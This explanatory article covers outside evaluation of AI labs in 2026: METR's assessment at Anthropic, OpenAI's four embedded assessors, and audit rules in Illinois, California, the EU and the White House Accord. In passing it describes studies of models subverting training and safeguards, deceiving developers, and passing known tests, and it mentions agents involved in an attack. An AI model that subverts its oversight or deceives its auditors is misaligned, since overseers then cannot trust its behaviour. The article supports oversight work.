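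Readers can check only a small part of this work. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and the agreement for this project let Anthropic redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It complained that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it thought ideal.

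McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that describing what was driving the speed-up would help competitors go faster too, increasing the danger METR was warning about. This is a better reason for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment, and Anthropic did let METR publish the unwelcome conclusions. But METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might read it differently. The published estimates alone are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a very large one.

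Anthropic could reduce this problem, without publishing its methods, by showing the full report to another evaluator or a government agency, which would say whether it agreed with METR. The October agreement is also supposed to have narrower categories for redaction. METR's first report under that agreement will show whether Anthropic removes less in practice.

METR could not require Anthropic to act on its findings. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish new safety measures and its own analysis, including how it measured up against its own safety policy. Others called for new regulation in response, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Of the factors multiplied earlier, METR had improved the chances of seeing, recognising and reporting a problem, but action still depended mostly on Anthropic.

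### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It calls the outsiders "embedded assessors" and has given each organisation a separate task. They can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

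Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has the longest announced assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the training and safeguards meant to control them or their successors. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

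OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can interview. If someone not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

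Attestation protects OpenAI and readers from mistakes. An engineer may know one project well and be wrong about another, and a report that repeated her claim would give it more weight than it deserved. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a claim, Apollo reveals that somebody has made it. If only three people knew the facts, OpenAI could easily guess who had spoken. Colleagues of the three dismissed researchers might therefore say nothing. And unless OpenAI usually confirms true claims that embarrass it, readers cannot tell whether a claim it refuses to confirm is false or true but embarrassing.

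Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even when that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request them because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can describe how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it calls such rights "meta-transparency".

METR has a narrower job at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of what it did and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring, and it sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this covers less than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. The two organisations have also agreed in principle to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled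 its scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. The team will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. It will also receive a selection of OpenAI's tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

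Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The ban is a serious gap, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Transluce could find a similar danger in such a model and have to leave it out of its public report.

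However, Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is led by Zico Kolter and can halt releases. The committee can then compare what OpenAI's executives say with an outside account of some of the company's tests. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has the least independent role and is closer to an adviser than a monitor. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, which may well make OpenAI's models safer. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the results, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than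 $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods, and allow a delay before publication so that OpenAI can deal with sensitive problems. Because the field is small, a cooling-off period also guards against an assessor taking OpenAI's secrets to a rival.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
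|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual team members |
| Who sets the scope | METR chooses its methods and criteria | OpenAI and each assessor agree it in advance |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, with three subjects excluded | Selected models, data and documents |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team | Apollo and Transluce can speak to approved staff |
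| Publication | No veto, and redactions only in agreed categories | Redactions of confidential material, and extra limits for Transluce and Apollo |
| Payment | None | None for METR or Transluce |
| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo, one training run for METR's first assessment |
| Power to stop anything | None | None, but Transluce reports to a committee that can halt releases |

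### The dispute over employee-like access

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thought interviews were important because employees point out what outsiders have missed, as the Hugging Face investigators had found.

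Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they examine. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic lists such checks among the purposes of embedded evaluation, and METR can publish its views on Anthropic's practices. All three dismissed OpenAI researchers also criticised the new terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access shortly before he left. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already made a public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

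Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

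There is a reasonable case for limiting access this way. An evaluator checking whether a training run rewarded deception needs that run's records far more than the company's sales plans. Each extra person with full access raises the risk of a leak, and some of these organisations work with OpenAI's competitors. A narrow assignment can also give a small team time to examine one subject properly, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not have.

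But an evaluator with a narrow assignment is unlikely to discover a danger that nobody thought to include. Altman had promised something broader. OpenAI's announcement presents the programme as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord and doesn't mention his promise. OpenAI could have called these pilots a first step towards what he promised and given a date for the rest. So far it has said publicly only that it intends to go further, with a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027.

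Confidentiality cannot explain every restriction either. If Apollo's staff are trustworthy enough to see unreleased models, it is hard to see why OpenAI must be involved before they can talk seriously with an employee who isn't on the approved list.

### Why the evaluators accepted

Transluce says the pilot will give it internal information that outside evaluators generally have not had, and calls it a first step. Apollo agreed on the condition that it could publicly explain the limits of its work. In 2023 METR could not disclose its findings on GPT-4, so these terms are all clearly better than the ones the field started with. An evaluator that refuses them learns nothing about OpenAI's unreleased models, and no law yet seems likely to give it access on better terms soon.

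The drawback is that OpenAI can name four respected organisations when a politician or customer asks who checks its work, and few people who hear those names will read about the limits on interviews. METR had to correct a similar misunderstanding after its early work on GPT-4, when it had gained far less in return.

Evaluators also negotiate separately, so if one turns down a poor offer, the company can approach another, much as a factory owner in Gujarat could look for a more lenient auditor. They would have more bargaining power if they all refused to work below a common minimum. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association in the field, has published AEF-1, a standard on the conditions under which evaluators operate. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot, which is easier than refusing poor terms.

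Transluce has also promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI declines an important request, the public will learn about it from Transluce's report, even if the findings reveal little. Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January 2027.

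## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits of AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms with them. An Illinois law will require every large AI developer to hire an outside auditor once a year, starting in 2028. California has passed laws to set standards for auditors but does not require developers to hire one. European Union officials can examine the most powerful models themselves, and several leading developers have agreed to a code of practice that calls for outside evaluators. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump that includes external audits.

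| | Illinois | California | European Union | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The European Commission for its own evaluations, the developer under the code | The company |
| Who pays | The developer | Usually the developer | The Commission for its own evaluations, normally the developer under the code | The accord doesn't say |
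| Against what standard | The Act, including the developer's own safety framework | Industry standards, where they exist | The AI Act and the code | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Who reads the report | The state and the public, with redactions | The developer | EU officials | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad one | Possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing automatic | Possible fines of up to 3% of turnover, or limits on the model | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |

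### Illinois: an annual audit

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the laws SB 315 mainly copied, do not require annual independent audits. Both rely on what developers disclose about themselves, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley.

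The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities and how it controls models that only its own staff use.

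The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these rules and with its own framework. But the Act sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a developer that promises little will find the audit easier to pass. For example, the auditor can report a skipped test if the developer promised to check before release whether every model can help with biological weapons, but may have nothing to report if the developer promised only to consider testing. Publishing the frameworks limits this problem somewhat, because anyone can compare companies' promises.

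The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules would not have stopped Gujarat's pollution auditors from pleasing their clients, because the auditors wanted to be hired again the next year.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company may restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The Act also forbids developers from punishing safety staff who tell state or federal authorities, or certain colleagues, about a serious danger. It does not list the auditor among these recipients, so an employee who remembers the dismissals at OpenAI may be careful about what she tells an auditor.

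Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Illinois officials also get the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so they may see little more of it than the public does. Bank examiners, by contrast, can see all of a bank's records.

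The attorney general can use a bad report, which carries no penalty by itself, as evidence that a developer broke its framework. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A damaging report could cost a company far more by alarming its customers, if enough remains after redaction for them to understand it.

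### California: auditors without a duty to hire them

California's SB 813 became final on 9 September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI. Under the law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one of these organisations, and a California Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary.

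Earlier drafts of the law gave developers a strong reason to hire an auditor. In one, a developer sued for injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that an approved organisation had certified its model. A later draft reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. This change removed much of the incentive to hire an auditor, but also the danger that a lenient certificate would protect a careless company from the people it had harmed.

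The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors describe their services, qualifications and methods, but they do not have to pass an exam (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards.

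The auditor must give the client a report that lists any important gaps in the evidence or access, but the law does not require the client to publish it. The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint and remove it from the registry. However, a company that is happy with a lenient report has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the report. The person most likely to complain is an employee of the auditor, whom the law protects from retaliation.

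### The European Union: officials with powers of their own

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act does not require them to hire an auditor, and Cooley groups parts of it with the laws that rely on developers' own disclosures.

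But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from these developers. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began in August 2026.

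Routine outside review comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk and to report the results to the Commission's AI Office. They can skip the outside testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could abuse that exception by offering terms that no qualified evaluator would accept.

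### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that creates no legal duties. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

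Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an external auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so if it means to review only a tenth of its agents' actions, the auditor can confirm that it does so. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, though the companies are to meet to develop standards. The accord does not require anyone to publish a report.

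Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one term of the accord between Trump and six AI companies as "police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also stresses that the accord is voluntary. Still, all six companies, including Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code, committed to some outside review. The auditor's report also goes to independent directors, whereas OpenAI's outside directors had no comparable report in 2023.

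The accord's signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. A federal law could affect Illinois, which will let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own if the federal audits are at least roughly as strict. The accord itself shouldn't qualify, because it doesn't require an audit. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would mean early February 2027.

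### Four levels of assurance

None of these documents specifies how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that an audit's readers know how much confidence to place in it. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this level as the best of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At levels 3 and 4, the auditor relies on fewer assumptions still, and at level 4 could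 rule out any significant deception by the company.

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with making a biological weapon. A level 1 auditor, who gets access to the model and a description of the safeguards, writes 300 such requests, and the safeguards block them all. If they blocked only 99% of such requests, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so he can say with about 95% confidence that this version blocks at least 99% of requests like his. He can't say much about a skilled attacker whose requests look different, and he has to trust that customers use the same version with the same safeguards.

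A level 2 auditor also reads the company's records and interviews its engineers. Suppose she learns that the company has turned the safeguards off for some trusted business customers, who send 2% of all requests. If harmful requests are spread evenly, the company blocks 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, of them, so about three times as many get through as it claims. Attackers who hear about the exemption will try to use those customers' accounts, which would lower the true figure. She can report that the claim is false for the company as a whole, even though the level 1 test was sound. But she still has to trust that the records list every exempt customer and that nobody changed them before she arrived.

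This last kind of trust is why the top two levels are hard to reach. Brundage and colleagues think neither is yet technically or organisationally feasible. A company that wanted to deceive an auditor could show her real records and leave others out. To rule this out, the auditor would need to know about all of the company's computers and what they had been running, and to confirm that the model she tested is the one in use. Even the completeness test in the Hugging Face investigation relied on a log that OpenAI supplied.

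An auditor would also need to examine secrets that the company will not hand over. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools might summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the tool, and AI summaries have already misled investigators at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilot projects to make levels 3 and 4 practical.

Even a deep audit can go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Illinois requires only an annual audit. One auditor there could work at roughly level 2, since the law covers company-wide controls and gives access to unredacted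 documents, but another could rely mostly on what managers say. The audit report must describe the methods and information used, so a careful reader may be able to tell which kind of audit it was.

### An auditor of auditors

Auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues base their model for it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron collapsed. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects a selection of their audits, and can fine or bar the firms. Companies fund it through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its standards.

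The equivalent for AI would be a nonprofit that accredits auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the nonprofit could work at the speed of a private organisation. Unlike California's registry, it would not need to wait for a complaint before choosing a finished audit at random, reading the working papers and repeating some of the tests. The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked similarly.

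An oversight body can also lose its backer. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the idea. An AI oversight body would probably have powerful opponents from the start, and far fewer investors and accountants who already rely on it.

### Private auditors or public inspectors

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, partly because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, staff and flexibility. A private firm can offer higher salaries than a government and hire quickly. Several private auditors can also keep working for years under governments with different views, whereas a public inspectorate can lose its purpose or budget after one election. The federal government's recent retreat from police reform is an example.

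The case for public inspectors rests on their legal powers. Bank examiners, for example, don't have to negotiate for access, as METR does. Public inspectors can also use classified information about weapons and hackers that few private firms may see, and they don't depend on the company's goodwill for more work.

The United States has tried a weak form of government review. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Three months after the signing, the rules for these reviews were still confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked Trump to publish them. It makes sense to keep a model's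 weaknesses secret, but it is hard to know how much to trust officials' approval without knowing how they conduct the reviews.

The EU lets officials appoint outside experts, combining private-sector skills with public authority. That seems better than either alone, as long as the officials are willing to use their powers against companies that their own governments want to attract.

### Company fees or a common fund

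Audits funded by company fees are easy to start. The developer that creates the risk pays, more complicated companies pay more, and the legislature doesn't have to find any money. An auditor with several clients depends less on any one of them, and a firm that signs a false report may lose its reputation with everyone else. SB 813 allows companies to pay auditors at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

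Supporters of a common fund can point to Gujarat, where auditors reported far more honestly under a package of reforms that included central payment. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. A developer may be an auditor's largest client, and there are only a few developers, so losing one would hurt an AI auditor more than losing one factory would hurt an auditor in Gujarat.

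Illinois already requires each large developer to pay a share of what it costs the state to run the law, which is part of what an audit fund would need. The legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge and have the agency assign the auditors. No developer could then threaten to withhold payment from an auditor it disliked. In a hypothetical case where six developers each need a $5 million audit, the agency would collect $30 million a year.

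Whoever runs the fund would then face lobbying, and might choose the cheapest auditor or a friend. The fund would also need someone to check that the auditors do the work, as Gujarat's did. These drawbacks don't justify letting the developer choose, since it could also pick a lazy auditor.

### Fixed standards or expert judgement

With a fixed standard, a developer knows in advance what it has to do. Two auditors who apply the same test should reach similar results, so a developer has less to gain from looking for a lenient one. A court can also enforce the standard. An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 813 in which a state commission would have written minimum standards for obeying the law and advanced standards for going well beyond it. The final law has no such commission and leaves the agency to develop criteria for auditors.

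The argument for letting auditors use their own judgement is that nobody yet knows which tests to require. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer, and a test that is hard this year may be useless next year. Companies can also train their models to pass a known test. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and want auditors to choose their own measures and follow up what they find. Even if a model passed every required test, an experienced auditor might find something alarming in the records of how it behaved in use.

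But experts can judge the same risk differently. The company will want to hire one who calls it acceptable, and a judge will struggle to decide who is right. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting. Accountants have spent decades agreeing on what it means, but little is generally accepted yet about the safety of AI models.

Lawmakers can set audit procedures before they set a passing score, because an auditor can follow a procedure without knowing what score makes a model safe. They could require every auditor to interview staff in private, choose records at random, repeat some of the company's own tests and publish any refusal of access. The audit results would also show which tests predict real trouble, and lawmakers could later turn those tests into standards.

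### Too few auditors

Most people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and many own shares in those companies. Illinois's ban on financial interests could disqualify some of them from auditing if they keep their shares. California's rules bar former employees from auditing work they were responsible for at a company until a year after they leave. Both rules protect auditors' independence but shrink an already small pool of candidates.

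The optimistic reply is that few developers will need an auditor at first. If ten companies met Illinois's thresholds and each audit took twelve people six months, the audits would require 60 people working for a year, and the field could plausibly find that many. Much of the work is also ordinary auditing that accountants and security firms know how to do, such as checking whether managers approved a release or who could copy a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms without enough AI expertise could form consortia or hire subcontractors. A legal requirement also gives people a reason to enter the profession, and without one, enough auditors may never appear.

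Resident teams would be much harder to staff. The New York Fed assigned 12 to 40 people to each large bank. At that rate, ten AI developers would need 120 to 400 people. METR has placed six at Anthropic. If demand grows faster than the supply of experts, large consultancies may fill the gap with staff who can follow a checklist but would not recognise a dangerous result. Under California's registry law, licensed accountants and their firms already count as meeting the independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards require competence, but the accountants' own board, which may know little about AI, will judge whether they had it.

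Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, just as California's criteria for expert auditors are due and a year before California's registry has to open. The first developers to need an auditor may therefore have to decide for themselves who is qualified.
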